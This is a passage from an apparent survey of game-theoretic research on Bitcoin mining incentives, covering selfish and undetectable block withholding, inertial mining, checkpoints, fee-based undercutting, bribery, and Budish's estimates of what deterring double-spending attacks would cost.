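The theorem about attackers is a weaker answer to selfish mining than it appears, because the model keeps the difficulty fixed and selfish mining earns its profit only through the difficulty adjustment. Badertscher and colleagues leave variable difficulty to later work. The model also treats the price CR as a constant that doesn't react to an attack. So although the payoff is in dollars, the result neither relies on nor tests Nakamoto's claim that attackers would damage their own wealth.

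*A Rational Protocol Treatment of 51% Attacks*, a later paper by Badertscher, Lu and Zikas, two of whom worked on the earlier analysis, identifies another problem: the 2018 payoff leaves out the profit from spending coins twice. Adding a payment for creating a deep fork did not help, because in the model still nobody would attack as long as mining was profitable. Suppose a fork would bring in $10 million and mining earns $100,000 a day after costs. An honest miner can earn as much as the fork would bring in by mining for 100 more days, and the model sets no practical limit on how long mining may continue.

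They fix this by letting the block reward shrink over time, so that mining eventually stops being profitable. A large enough payment for forking then makes an attack worthwhile. With figures estimated for Ethereum Classic, which suffered three such attacks in August 2020, attacking is the better strategy. They propose that users wait for more blocks before treating a payment as final, with the number depending on the costs and gains of an attack. So profit can replace the assumption of an honest majority for some currencies and waiting times, but not in general.

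### Withholding that looks like a slow network

Nakamoto's argument also assumes that people will notice the withholding. If it leaves no trace, traders have no reason to react, so l is zero and any gain in coins makes withholding profitable. Bahrani and Weinberg construct an undetectable withholding strategy for a miner that loses every tie (γ = 0).

Anyone with a record of orphaned blocks could detect ordinary selfish mining from the pattern of forks. When all miners comply, forks come from network delay. Bahrani and Weinberg model this delay by letting several miners succeed in the same step. Miner *i* finds a block with probability ℓα_i, and the draw repeats until at least one miner succeeds. A larger ℓ means more delay and more forks. If all miners comply in this model, a fork is equally likely at every height of the chain, whatever happened at earlier heights. Under selfish mining,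 the chance of a fork depends on the forks just before it, because they are evidence of how many blocks the selfish miner still has hidden.

Their strategy removes this dependence by giving up some profitable forks. The miner picks a target rate β and makes each height fork with probability β. Once the outcome at one height is settled, it calculates the probability P that it will find a block at the next height it can safely keep hidden. If it finds one, it uses the block to create a fork with probability β/P, and otherwise publishes the block without a fork. The overall chance of a fork is P × β/P, which is β regardless of what happened at earlier heights. If the miner needs a block immediately to win an existing fork, it publishes that block straight away.

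For example, a miner with 40% of the power might aim for one fork every 60 blocks, about Bitcoin's rate in 2013. When the miner has no hidden blocks and there was no fork at the last height, P is 40%, so the miner hides a new block about 4% of the time. If the miner has one hidden block that it intends to use for a fork, the next block will be safe only if the miner finds both of the next two blocks. P is then 16%, and the miner uses that block for another fork about 10% of the time.

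To create a fork, the miner waits until someone else publishes a block at the same height and then releases its own. When forks are rare, it loses only if the others find both of the next two blocks, which has probability (1 − α)². As with ordinary selfish mining, the deviation pays if the miner accounts for less than α of the orphaned blocks:

(1 − α)² < α, or α > (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 38.2%.

That threshold is not far above the 33.3% needed for ordinary selfish mining with γ = 0. The tree of blocks has exactly the same probability distribution as one built by compliant miners with slightly more delay.

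The same 38.2% is enough when the network already has delays, though the proof is harder. Some forks then happen by accident, and to avoid disturbing their pattern, the miner must base its probability of causing the next fork only on the public record of forks. If the miner imitates a much slower network, with forks at about 13% of heights, the threshold falls to 35.9%. A miner of any size can profit if it wins every tie.

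The gain is very small, however. By Bahrani and Weinberg's formula, the miner with 40% of the power and one fork every 60 blocks increases its share of the chain by less than 0.1 percentage points, or about 40 extra blocks a year on top of roughly 21,000. Ordinary selfish mining would raise its share to 48.4%, or about 12 extra blocks a day. More forks bring more profit, but they also raise the orphan rate, which Bahrani and Weinberg acknowledge might lower the price even if nobody suspects withholding. In this example, a lasting price fall of 0.2% would cancel the gain.

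So a miner above the threshold may have little reason to use the strategy. The construction still refutes the general argument that withholding is visible and therefore doesn't pay. That argument shows universal compliance to be an equilibrium only if every profitable deviation is visible, and in this model at least one isn't. No pool had 38.2% of Bitcoin's mining power in October 2026, but Bahrani and Weinberg don't show that smaller miners lack an undetectable strategy of their own.

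Bahrani and Weinberg's definition of "undetectable" covers only the shape of the block tree. A hidden block is older than the block it competes with, and its timestamp or transactions may reveal this. They think it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to imitate the timing of real delays. But miners can easily fake timestamps, so if a suspicious pattern of timestamps could crash the price, someone who wanted a crash could create that pattern.

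A public pool would also have trouble hiding the plan from its members, because it has to ask them to withhold new blocks and to build on blocks that nobody else has seen. They would notice and could leave. A large miner that owns all its machines has no members to hide the plan from, and it can use a new payment address for every block.

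## The view that a different mining strategy restores the equilibrium

Selfish mining is profitable only because the other miners follow the longest-chain rule, which the validity rules don't require. On this view, proof of work is sound, and the problem is how miners choose between branches or how the protocol pays them.

Mueller-Frank and colleagues make the most direct case. They keep the standard mining game, including secret blocks and the share payoff, and change only the miners' strategy.

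### How inertial mining works

Under inertial mining, miners publish every block immediately and extend the chain as long as there is only one. If a fork appears, a miner stays on its current branch and switches only to a branch that is at least I blocks longer than every other, where I is the same for all miners. If the block it was working on gets two successors at the same moment, the miner uses a public random number to choose between them. All miners see the same number, so they all pick the same branch.

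Suppose the selfish miner from the earlier example, with 30% of the power, finds a block and hides it. Seven times in ten, another miner finds the next block, and the selfish miner releases its own to create a tie. It wins half of these ties by random draw, compared with 65% under the longest-chain rule. If it loses the draw, the other miners build on the rival block until the selfish miner is I blocks ahead. If I is six, a miner with 30% of the power has only about a 0.6% chance of ever gaining that many blocks on the rest.

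The selfish miner also finds the second block three times in ten. This was its best situation under the longest-chain rule, but inertial miners who have already built on their own branch switch to a longer one only if its lead reaches I. If the selfish miner releases its branch as soon as the others find their first block, it gets the same even chance as in a tie.

When everyone follows inertial mining, nothing looks different from the longest-chain rule, as noted earlier, because there are no forks to switch between.

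If every miner has less than half the mining power, universal inertial mining is provably a Nash equilibrium of the standard game for any large enough I. Inertial mining is therefore weakly incentive compatible, but not strongly, because the equilibrium in which the largest miner ends up with the whole chain still exists.

### Counting killed blocks

It is fairly easy to see that selfish mining fails against inertial miners, but harder to rule out all other deviations. The proof rules them out by counting what each of the deviator's blocks achieves.

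Suppose that over T steps a deviator with power α gets L of its own blocks into the chain and keeps K of the others' blocks out. Mueller-Frank and colleagues call the latter "killed" blocks. The others find about (1 − α)T blocks, so the deviator's share of the chain is

L ÷ [L + (1 − α)T − K].

This is at most α if L ≤ αL + α(1 − α)T − αK, which rearranges to

αK + (1 − α)L ≤ α(1 − α)T.

A compliant miner has K = 0 and L = αT, so the two sides are equal. For the selfish miner with 30% of the power under the longest-chain rule, the earlier table gives L = 4,470 and K = 2,940 out of 17,350 blocks found. The left side is 4,011 and the right side is about 3,644, so selfish mining pays.

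In this accounting, each block the deviator keeps is worth 1 − α and each block it orphans is worth α. The deviator finds about αT blocks, so it gains only if they are worth more than 1 − α each on average. A block that it publishes immediately on the common branch is worth at most 1 − α. The proof therefore has to show that the expected value of a withheld or misplaced block is also at most 1 − α.

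The proof assigns every killed block to one of the deviator's blocks. The compliant miners all work on the same branch and publish immediately, so no two of their blocks have the same height. If one of their blocks is killed, the block at that height in the final chain must belong to the deviator, who must have withheld it or built it away from the common branch. The proof normally assigns the killed block to that block. If that block is more than J blocks above the start of a run of such blocks, the proof assigns the killed block to the first block of the run instead.

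A withheld block can get into the chain in three main ways:

- The deviator finds the next block as well, with probability α, and can release the first one unopposed. It keeps a block and kills nothing at that height, which is worth 1 − α.
- Another miner finds the next block, with probability 1 − α, and the deviator wins the random draw half of the time. It keeps one block and kills one, which is worth 1.
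- The deviator loses the draw but later gets I blocks ahead, which is very unlikely if I is large.

Leaving out the third case, the expected value is at most

α(1 − α) + (1 − α)/2 = (1 − α)(α + ½).

For a miner with a share α of the mining power, a published block is worth 1 − α, and a withheld block is worth less than that whenever α is below one half. With 30% of the power, a withheld block is worth at most 0.56, compared with 0.70 for a published one. With 45%, the figures are 0.52 and 0.55.

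The deviator might also build a long secret run that kills many blocks at once. The compliant miners find blocks faster than the deviator, so the chance of such a run shrinks exponentially with its length. A large enough J makes this contribution negligible, and an I well above J makes the third case's contribution negligible too.

The last step extends the bound from average block counts to the average share. Early blocks don't affect a long-run share, so a deviator can restart its strategy from the current block after a bad run. If some strategy earned more than α on average, restarting it after bad runs would earn more than α with certainty, which the bound on block counts rules out.

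### How long a lead, and what forks would cost

Mueller-Frank and colleagues do not calculate how large I has to be. They conjecture that a practical value is enough unless the largest miner is extremely close to half the power. But their proof does imply a rough upper limit, because the two small contributions only have to fit into the gap between (1 − α)(α + ½) and 1 − α. Solving that inequality numerically gives these values:

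| Power of the largest miner | Lead I that is enough | Time to mine that many blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 27% | 22 | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| 30% | 34 | 5 hours 40 minutes |
| 40% | about 240 | 1.7 days |
| 45% | more than 1,000 | more than a week |
| 48% | more than 10,000 | more than two months |

The proof's estimates are loose, so a much smaller lead may work. A coalition counts as one miner in the theorem. Foundry USA and AntPool together had about 48% of the mining power in October 2026, so a value of I chosen for Foundry's 27% alone might not stop the two from gaining by deviating together.

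A large I makes accidental forks, which never occur in the model, last longer and waste more blocks. Suppose network delay leaves half of the mining power on each of two branches. Under the longest-chain rule, the next block usually ends the fork. If miners strictly follow inertial mining with I = 22, the two halves stay apart until one branch is 22 blocks longer. That takes 22², or 484, blocks on average, about 3.4 days, and the miners on the shorter branch then lose about 231 blocks.

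Mueller-Frank and colleagues suggest using a random draw to settle forks of one block, and believe the proof still applies. This would deal with nearly all accidental forks. They also think inertial mining can be made robust to longer network outages, but prove nothing about such outages. In a case like the six-block fork of July 2015, inertial miners on the losing branch might keep extending it for much longer than miners did then.

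The random number must also be unpredictable when a miner publishes, or a deviator would release its block only when it knew it would win. Mueller-Frank and colleagues say miners could derive the number from the blocks themselves using standard cryptography.

Inertial mining needs no change to Bitcoin's validity rules, so miners could adopt it without anyone's permission. But the theorem assumes that all other miners have adopted it with the same I. A single miner who switches gets no protection and, after an accidental fork, may keep extending a branch that everyone else has left. Miners also can't check who has switched, because the two strategies look identical until there is a fork.

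Users would probably have to switch too. Their software follows the longest chain. If a deviator published a branch five blocks longer than the other miners' branch, wallets would show the payments on the longer branch while most miners were building on the shorter one.

### Would miners stay on a shorter branch?

Inertial mining deters a deviator only if the deviator believes that the other miners will stay on a shorter branch. Nash equilibrium doesn't test whether they would want to stay there once the longer branch exists. The share payoff can't show this either, because it is a long-run average and no finite number of lost blocks changes it.

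Suppose instead that miners care about what each block earns. When the deviator's lead is small, a miner benefits from staying on the other miners' branch if they stay too. Together they find blocks faster than the deviator, so their branch will probably win and a block on the deviator's branch will probably earn nothing.

This changes when the lead is close to I. Suppose I is 22 and a deviator with 27% of the power is 21 blocks ahead. If a small miner adds a block to the longer branch, the lead reaches 22, everyone switches, and the block is safe. If it adds the block to the shorter branch, the lead falls to 20, and the deviator still has about a 14% chance of gaining the two blocks it needs to reach 22. A miner with no earlier blocks on the shorter branch does better by switching early.

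If miners expect this, a lead of 21 becomes almost as good as a lead of 22, and the same temptation may then appear at 20. Miners with blocks on the shorter branch have a reason to resist, since they would lose those blocks by switching. The problem hardly matters if it stays near the threshold, because a miner with 27% of the mining power has less than one chance in a billion of ever gaining 21 blocks on the rest. It would matter a great deal if it spread down to leads of two or three, but the theorem doesn't show whether it would.

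### Checkpoints and approval weights

*Achieving Consensus on Blockchains* (Ebrahimi, Guennewig and colleagues, 2025) addresses the credibility problem directly by using a stricter equilibrium concept, which requires every miner's strategy to be a best response after every public history, including histories with forks. In the model, miners discount the future and care about how many coins each branch gives them. Coins on a branch are worth more when more of the other miners' power is working on that branch.

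They find that the longest-chain rule fails this test when miners differ enough in power and in the coins they hold on different branches. Suppose that a fork is one block shorter than the main chain, and only the fork contains B coins belonging to a miner with power p. The miner can add a block to the main chain and earn the reward R for certain. Or it can add the block to the fork, which creates a tie, and then try to win the tie with one more block. If the others stay on the main chain and the miner hardly discounts the future, the second option is better when

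p(B + R) > R.

For a miner with 27% of the power and a reward of 3.125 bitcoin, about 8.5 bitcoin on the fork is enough.

That failure requires a fork to exist already, and Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a miner who is only receiving coins has no reason to create one. So the failure makes the longest-chain rule unreliable after a fork, but it doesn't stop universal compliance from being a Nash equilibrium. A miner who has bought something, however, may want to fork the chain to erase the payment. In their example, the seller delivers after one further block, and the attack is profitable for a miner with 27% of the mining power if the payment exceeds about 54 bitcoin.

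The first remedy is a checkpoint. Miners agree on a recent block and ignore every branch that starts before it. In the simplest version, this is the block just before the tip of the longest chain. Sellers deliver only once the payment is behind the checkpoint. Nobody can gain by trying to erase a payment, however much mining power they have, because the other miners will never work on the branch that erases it. The rule is an equilibrium after every history, under a mild condition on how much a miner spends in the block it is adding.

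Checkpoints are riskier than inertial mining when messages are late. Inertial miners reunite once one branch is far enough ahead, but miners who disagree about a checkpoint stay on separate branches permanently. Ebrahimi and colleagues estimate that a Bitcoin block takes about 11 seconds to reach everyone, so about 1.8% of blocks meet a competing block in that time, or two to three a day. A one-block fork is harmless under their rule. But the fork data described earlier include seven longer forks in under four years, and if the checkpoint were only one block back, any of these could have split Bitcoin permanently.

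Placing the checkpoint further back reduces this risk, but it leaves more blocks after the checkpoint that miners can contest and makes sellers wait longer. Newcomers can work out the longest chain from the current tree of blocks, but not the checkpoint, because the checkpoint depends on the order in which blocks appeared.

The second remedy, the approval-weighted rule, applies to the blocks after the checkpoint. Miners extend the branch that benefits the miners with the most combined power, even if it is shorter. Suppose three miners have 45%, 35% and 20% of the power. A four-block branch pays the second and third miners, so its weight is 55%. A three-block branch pays the first and second, so its weight is 80%, and everyone extends that one. A large miner has no reason to fight for a branch it prefers, because its power already counts towards that branch's weight.

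The rule would fail if miners could buy support. A miner could add the largest miner's power to its own branch by including a small payment to that miner in its new block. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore require new blocks to carry no payments while a fork is unresolved. With this restriction, the rule is an equilibrium for any distribution of power, but the payment system stops working during every fork. Miners also have to know each other's power and who owns which coins, and a Bitcoin miner can hide both by using fresh addresses.

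Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that each rule is an equilibrium but not that it is the only one, so both results concern weak incentive compatibility. They solve the credibility problem that inertial mining leaves unsolved. But every block in their model becomes public immediately, so they don't show that either rule would stop selfish mining.

### Paying the next miner

Other proposals keep the longest-chain rule and change what miners earn. In *Blockchain Mining Games with Pay Forward*, Koutsoupias, Lazos and colleagues (2019) let the finder of a block leave part of its reward, w, to whoever finds the next block on that branch. In their main case, one large miner with mining power p pays nothing forward, while all the other miners follow the rule and pay w forward.

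If the large miner also complies, it collects a forward payment whenever one of its blocks follows another miner's, which happens at a fraction p(1 − p) of heights. If it instead tries to make its own branch win, its winning blocks tend to come in runs, and only the first block of each run earns the payment. Koutsoupias and colleagues show that deviating always reduces its income from forward payments, so a large enough w makes compliance the better choice.

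They apply this to the two games of Kiayias and colleagues. In the game without withholding, compliance is the large miner's best response for any share of mining power below 50%, up from about 42%. In the game where miners can hold blocks back but everyone knows the blocks exist, the proven threshold rises from 30.8% to 34.4%, and their numerical estimate rises from about 33% to about 38%. Neither game lets miners keep blocks secret, so these figures don't show what would happen in Bitcoin.

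The other miners bear the cost of these payments, which raise the large miner's income from p to p + p(1 − p)w. With 45% of the power and w at a tenth of a block reward, the large miner would get about 47.5% of the rewards. Koutsoupias and colleagues point out that the other miners, as a group, would lose less by tolerating the deviation and paying nothing. The payments prevent deliberate forks but make the split of rewards less fair.

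Each small miner may still want to pay, because if it doesn't, the large miner immediately tries to replace the small miner's block. A large miner with 44% of the power succeeds at least 24% of the time, so paying w is better than risking replacement if w is below about 0.14 of a block reward. Koutsoupias and colleagues find an equilibrium of this kind when the large miner has up to 44% of the power, all the others are tiny, no one can withhold blocks, and races last at most eight blocks.

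Within those limits, pay-forward achieves weak incentive compatibility for a modified rule in which small miners pay and the large one doesn't. The result doesn't cover Bitcoin's actual distribution of mining power, which includes several large pools. For the game with withholding, the analysis shows only that the large miner would comply, not that the others would want to pay.

### Rewards that survive a lost block

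In *FruitChains*, Pass and Shi (2017) proposed a protocol in which a miner loses little when its block is orphaned. One part of the hash from each attempt at the puzzle determines whether the miner has found a block, and another part determines whether it has found a "fruit", which is much easier to find. Fruits contain the payments, and blocks collect the fruits. A fruit has to refer to a recent block, but any of the next several blocks can include it. If a selfish miner orphans a block, the fruits in it can still go into a later one.

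*FruitChains* reaches an approximate equilibrium, in which no coalition with less than a certain fraction of the mining power can gain more than a small amount, ε, over its fair share by deviating. *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs* extends this guarantee. When the payoff is the share of rewards, the guarantee holds against any coalition of fewer than half the miners, if all miners are equally powerful and the difficulty is fixed. When the payoff is coins minus costs, it holds even against a coalition of all the miners but one. Stouka and Zacharias (2023) add in *On the decentralization of Fruitchains* that frequent small rewards steady a miner's income, as a pool does.

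The FruitChains guarantee may require impractical settings. *Optimal Reward Allocation via Proportional Splitting* (2025) calls the theoretical bounds unrealistic and proposes a related design, FairChain, which splits rewards in proportion to mining power. FairChain has the same guarantee and does better than FruitChains at smaller parameter values.

Simulations also suggest more modest protection. Perešíni and colleagues found that selfish mining on FruitChains becomes profitable for a single miner with about 38% of the mining power, whatever the value of γ. With three selfish miners, each needs 25%, and with seven, each needs 13%, which is only slightly more than under Bitcoin's rule. They also cite an earlier analysis by Zhang and Preneel, in which a selfish miner at γ = 0 earns more on FruitChains than on Bitcoin. These results are hard to compare with the theorem because miners in the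 simulations earn rewards for blocks as well as fruits, while Sliwinski and Wattenhofer say that blocks earn nothing in the original design.

They regard that as the main weakness of FruitChains. Blocks decide the order of payments, so if a lost block costs nothing, a miner can keep trying to reverse its own payments. A miner also earns nothing by including other miners' fruits, and it could save effort by filling its own fruits with dummy payments. So FruitChains is weakly incentive compatible only approximately. Miners would gain almost nothing from many deviations but would also lose nothing, and the protocol depends on a majority that complies anyway.

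Strongchain, another design that Perešíni and colleagues simulated, rewards near-misses at the puzzle and counts them when miners compare branches. A single selfish miner then needs 46% of the mining power, and two need 32% each. These thresholds are higher than Bitcoin's, but they cover only one deviation, selfish mining, so they don't prove that compliance is an equilibrium.

### Penalising both sides of a fork

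Sliwinski and Wattenhofer make deviations costly with the design described earlier, in which a block loses part of its reward for every block it conflicts with. Two blocks conflict if neither refers to the other, directly or through blocks in between. A block that its finder withholds for too long becomes "stale" and then earns nothing and can't cause penalties for anyone else.

Conflicts are mutual, so a deviator can take rewards from others only by giving up at least as much itself. Suppose that a coalition would earn A by complying and the other miners H, and that a deviation costs each side x. The coalition's share falls if

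(A − x)/(A + H − 2x) < A/(A + H),

which simplifies to A < H. A minority coalition therefore loses both income and share, so the result doesn't depend on which of the two miners care about. This rules out selfish mining.

This is the strongest result among these proposals, but it establishes only weak incentive compatibility because other equilibria exist. In Sliwinski and Wattenhofer's example of another equilibrium, four miners have equal power, and the first two comply. The fourth threatens to cause as many penalties as possible forever if it has received a block from each of the other three by the start of the second round. The third miner avoids this by not publishing in the first round. The fourth then never has to carry out its threat, and no miner can gain by changing strategy alone.

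The threat isn't credible, because the fourth miner would lose its own rewards by carrying it out. An equilibrium concept like that of Ebrahimi and colleagues would therefore exclude this example. Sliwinski and Wattenhofer suggest that every equilibrium with a non-compliant miner relies on such a threat, but they don't prove it. If they are right, the design might be strongly incentive compatible once such threats are ruled out.

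Sliwinski and Wattenhofer's design would require Bitcoin to replace its chain with a web of references between blocks and rewrite its reward rules, whereas inertial mining changes only the miners' behaviour. Compliant miners would also pay penalties whenever network delay made their blocks conflict. Sliwinski and Wattenhofer assume a fixed difficulty and leave its adjustment to later work. The penalties apply only to block rewards, so users could still pay fees directly to a particular miner, and an outsider could still bribe miners to deviate.

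## Whether fees, bribes and outside gains belong in the game

Most of the results so far assume that every block earns the same reward and that miners make money only by mining. Neither assumption is quite true. Bitcoin's fixed reward halves about every four years, so miners will eventually depend on fees, which vary from block to block. Outsiders can also pay miners to break the rules, or profit if the currency collapses. Rules that are incentive compatible without these payments may no longer be once a model includes them.

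### Rich blocks and poor blocks

Fees are still a tiny part of miners' income. In November 2026 AntPool found a block with 11,255 transactions, the second most in Bitcoin's history, and collected about $180 in fees out of a total of about $237,000, according to 品傳媒's *比特幣史上第二多交易區塊出爐 1.1萬筆交易手續費僅約180美元* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Later that month, fees averaged about 0.019 bitcoin a block. But the fixed reward will halve again around April 2028 and, with further halvings, would fall below fees in the mid-2050s if fees stayed at that level.

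Kroll and colleagues expected fees to stay small. A miner gains by accepting any fee above zero, and an agreement to refuse low fees would collapse because each member could earn more by breaking it. This reasoning works while blocks have spare room, but if users want to make more transactions than fit, they have to outbid one another.

When fees are the main reward, a miner may earn more by replacing a high-fee block than by extending it. Carlsten, Kalodner and colleagues analysed this deviation, known as undercutting, in *On the Instability of Bitcoin Without the Block Reward* (2016). According to Budish's summary in *Trust at Scale* (2023), they found that following the longest-chain rule is an equilibrium only if the fixed part of the reward is large enough.

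Suppose, for example, that Foundry USA, with 27% of the mining power, finds a block containing 1.9 bitcoin in fees, and transactions worth another 0.1 arrive afterwards. A miner with 10% of the power finds the next block. It can extend Foundry's block and take the 0.1, or build a rival block and choose from all 2.0 bitcoin of fees. The table gives the miner's expected income from this one block, in bitcoin.

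| What the miner does | No fixed reward | Fixed reward of 3.125 |
|---|---|---|
| Extends the rich block | 0.10 | 3.23 |
| Forks and takes all the fees; the others comply | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Forks and takes half the fees; all but Foundry join the fork | 0.73 | 3.01 |

In the second row, the others stay on Foundry's block, so the fork wins only if the miner also finds the next block. In the third row, the poor block leaves 1.0 bitcoin for whoever extends it, compared with 0.1 on the rich block. The larger sum attracts the other miners and protects the poor block from undercutting, much as the forward payments of Koutsoupias and colleagues protect small miners.

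More generally, let R be the fixed reward, F the fees in the rich block and f the fees that have arrived since. Forking against compliant opponents who never join the fork pays if

α(R + F + f) > R + f.

Just after a rich block, f is close to zero. Without a fixed reward, a miner of any size then gains by forking, so universal compliance is not an equilibrium. With today's reward and average fees, a miner would need 99.4% of the mining power to gain this way. Treating the reward as constant is therefore harmless for Bitcoin today, but would not be if miners earned only fees.

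A backlog of well-paying transactions would weaken the incentive to replace a rich block. If there are always enough of them to fill the next block too, a miner earns about as much by extending the rich block as by replacing it. Badertscher and colleagues needed a similar condition for their results on fees.

### When mining does not pay

Fees build up gradually, so just after a block there may be too few to cover a miner's electricity. Carlsten and colleagues pointed out that miners might then switch off their machines and wait, which creates a "mining gap". Kim and Seo (2024), in *Mind the Gap in the Mining Game*, work out when this happens if each miner chooses how long to wait after each block. In equilibrium there is no gap exactly when

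R(0) ≥ e + [α/(1 − α)] × D.

Here R(0) is the income from a block found immediately after the last one, e is the average running cost of finding a block, α is the largest miner's power, and D is the average amount of fees that arrive before the next block if everyone is mining. Because of the second term on the right, a large miner may wait even when mining would cover its electricity costs, since finding a block early means giving up a good chance of finding a more valuable one later. Larger miners therefore start mining later than small ones.

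For a miner with Foundry's 27% share, average fees add only 0.007 bitcoin to the requirement. Bitcoin has no gap if the running cost of a block is below about 3.118 bitcoin. If there is no fixed reward and no backlog, R(0) is zero and a gap is certain.

A mining gap leaves machines idle, which makes it cheaper for an attacker to get a majority of the mining power in use. It also encourages miners to merge. Kim and Seo show that when a gap exists, two miners earn at least as much together as apart, because the merged miner could always copy what the two did separately.

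The difficulty adjustment may not settle either. When miners wait, the difficulty falls. This makes blocks easier to find and also leads miners to start sooner, so the correction can overshoot. For identical miners and steadily arriving fees, each adjustment multiplies a small error in the difficulty by −r, where r is the fixed reward divided by the fees that arrive in ten minutes. If r is 1.5, an error of 1% becomes 1.5% in the other direction, then 2.25% in the original direction, and block times swing increasingly widely.

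Kim and Seo conclude from 2022 and 2023 data that Bitcoin came close to this unstable range, though they found no sign that miners were deliberately waiting. A gap with a stable difficulty would have needed fees above $135,000 a block, roughly a hundred times the average in late 2026. Their model probably overstates the danger, because it assumes every miner has the same running cost and a fixed number of machines. Owners of inefficient machines might instead shut them down for good after a halving, and the remaining miners could then mine profitably all the time.

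### The saboteur's game

Fees come from the protocol, but Kroll and colleagues also considered an attacker who gains from outside it. They called this a Goldfinger attack, after the film villain who plans to contaminate the gold in Fort Knox so that his own becomes more valuable. The attacker might be a government that wants to stop illegal trade, a protest movement, or an investor who has bet that the currency's price will fall.

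One model has two players. Bond stands for everyone who uses Bitcoin, and the currency is worth B to them. Auric gains A if the currency is destroyed. Bond first sets the total mining reward, C, and miners spend that amount on mining. Auric can then destroy the currency by spending slightly more than C.

Auric attacks if A is greater than C, so if A is less than B, Bond sets C equal to A and keeps B − A. If A is greater than B, saving the currency costs Bond more than it is worth to him, and Auric destroys it. The currency therefore survives only if the mining reward is at least as large as the saboteur's gain. Kroll and colleagues compare this reward to a tax that users pay for Bitcoin's survival.

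Bond may not know A. Suppose B is 100 and A is equally likely to be any value from zero to some maximum. If the maximum is 40, Bond pays 40 and the currency is safe. If the maximum is 200, Bond does best to pay 50 and accept a 75% chance of losing everything. Auric might therefore succeed by bluffing. If users believe a determined attacker exists, they may give up on the currency. Its price would then fall, making mining less rewarding and a real attack cheaper.

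The model gives a useful condition on the reward, but nobody in Bitcoin plays Bond's part. The protocol's schedule, the price and the fees determine the reward, and each user would prefer that others paid for security. The model also has no time period, so it doesn't specify whether an hour's reward or a year's has to match the saboteur's gain.

### Threats and bribes

An outsider who only wants to block certain payments may not need to attack. In feather-forking, which Bonneau and colleagues credit to Andrew Miller, a miner announces that it will try to orphan any block containing a payment on its blacklist, but will give up if it falls too far behind.

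Suppose a pool with 27% of the power makes this threat and would give up as soon as another miner extended the offending block. It would succeed if it found the next two blocks, a chance of about 7.3%. A miner who includes a blacklisted payment therefore risks an expected loss of about 0.23 bitcoin, or around $17,000 at the price in early November 2026. Few payments carry a fee that large, so other miners who believe the threat do better to leave the payment out.

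Carrying out the threat would cost the pool about 0.62 bitcoin on average, because it would often find one block of its fork and then lose it. But if everyone obeys, the pool never has to carry it out. This is a Nash equilibrium in which a valid payment never gets into the chain, even though every miner earns its usual share of the blocks. A stricter equilibrium concept that also covers off-path behaviour would rule it out, unless the pool values the censorship, or a reputation for keeping its word, at more than 0.62 bitcoin.

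A briber does not need to threaten miners. The cheapest bribe pays a miner to leave a transaction out of a block, since the miner loses only the fee. In AntPool's block of 11,255 transactions, fees averaged less than two cents per transaction. However, the briber would have to pay again for every block, and any miner who refused could include the transaction.

Paying miners to support a fork costs more, but how much more depends on what they expect. Suppose a small miner thinks the briber's branch will win with probability q. A block there pays R with probability q, and a block on the other branch pays R with probability 1 − q. The bribe per block must be at least

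(1 − 2q)R,

which is 0.625 bitcoin if q is 40% and nothing if q is above 50%. The coordination problem described earlier thus makes bribery cheap once enough miners expect it to work. In 2015 Bonneau and colleagues knew of no rigorous analysis of how miners might use side payments to recruit others into a cartel.

### How the cost of security grows

Budish asks how large the mining reward must be to deter an attacker who can buy or rent a majority of the power. The argument has three steps. First, as Kroll and colleagues also found, spending on mining rises until it equals the reward. If N is the total amount of computing power, c is what one unit costs to run for ten minutes (including the cost of the machine), and p is the reward per block, then

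N · c = p.

Second, an attacker with A times as much power as the other miners, for a time of t blocks, spends A · N · c · t. If the attack is worth V, the system is safe only when

A · N · c · t > V.

Combining these gives

p > V/(A · t).

Users have to pay the block reward p every ten minutes for as long as the currency exists, while an attacker needs to gain V only once. If the currency becomes more useful and V doubles, p has to double too. Banks face less of this problem because one system of police and courts can protect a huge number of payments.

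Budish calculates the cheapest double-spending attack for different lengths of time that sellers wait before delivering. The third column applies these results to the November 2026 reward of about $237,000.

| Seller waits | Cost of the attack, in block rewards | Largest gain that today's reward deters | Reward per block needed to deter a $1 billion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 13 | $3.1 million | $76 million |
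| 1 day | 176 | $42 million | $5.7 million |
| 1 week | 1,100 | $260 million | $0.9 million |

With a one-hour wait, protection against a $1 billion attack would cost about $4 trillion a year.

These costs don't account for the rewards a successful attacker collects on its branch. Budish proves that these rewards cover the attack's entire cost if the attack runs as efficiently as ordinary mining, ends before the difficulty changes and doesn't change the coin's price.

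The standard game can't represent this attack because it fixes each miner's power. Budish therefore adds a simple game in which each of I players chooses how much power to buy and whether to attack. An equilibrium without an attack requires

p ≥ V/(1 + 1/I),

where p is now the total reward over the length of an attack. With seven players, the reward has to be at least 87.5% of what the attack would bring in. This is a condition for weak incentive compatibility, with buying a majority among the available strategies.

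### Replies to Budish

The most important reply is the earlier argument that an attack would crash the price and devalue the attacker's own machines. Budish accepts this as the likely reason nobody had attacked Bitcoin. If the machines become worthless, an outsider loses about $10 billion and an insider, who needs only half as many, loses about $5 billion. But such a crash would also make sabotage more attractive. Stealing by double-spending is cheap if an attack barely affects the price, while an attack that destroys the currency gives anyone who wants that outcome a way to achieve it.

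This protection could also weaken even without a fall in the coin's price. Older machines that are too inefficient for everyday mining could still be used in a short attack, and a halving of the block reward would leave more of them idle and cheap.

Other replies add people who would respond to an attack. Users and developers could agree to ignore the attacker's branch. Courts could pursue the thief. In a 2020 model by Moroz and colleagues, the victim gathers a majority of the mining power and restores the original chain. Checkpoints would limit how far back an attacker could rewrite the chain. Budish accepts the first three arguments as valid but objects that they rely on trusted people, the law, or every large user being able to raise a majority at short notice, when Bitcoin was supposed to work without such support.

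That objection is fair if the question is whether Bitcoin can work without courts and trusted people, but it matters less to whether miners and attackers do best by complying. A model that counts an attacker's gains outside the protocol should also count the punishments the attacker may face there. Otherwise it will overstate how many attacks are profitable.

Budish also describes the argument as conditional, saying that if Bitcoin came to handle payments on the scale of global finance, its security would become absurdly expensive. The formula doesn't imply that an attack is profitable now, because it may be impossible to double-spend enough in an hour to make it worthwhile.

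### Betting on a fall

A price fall deters a miner only if the miner loses by it. Miners can avoid that loss by selling coins short, a position that gains when the price drops. For the earlier miner, which has 30% of the mining power and withholds blocks for a year, that year's earnings, its savings and two more years of rewards come to about 158,000 bitcoin. Selling that many short would offset its loss from a price fall, and selling more would let it profit.

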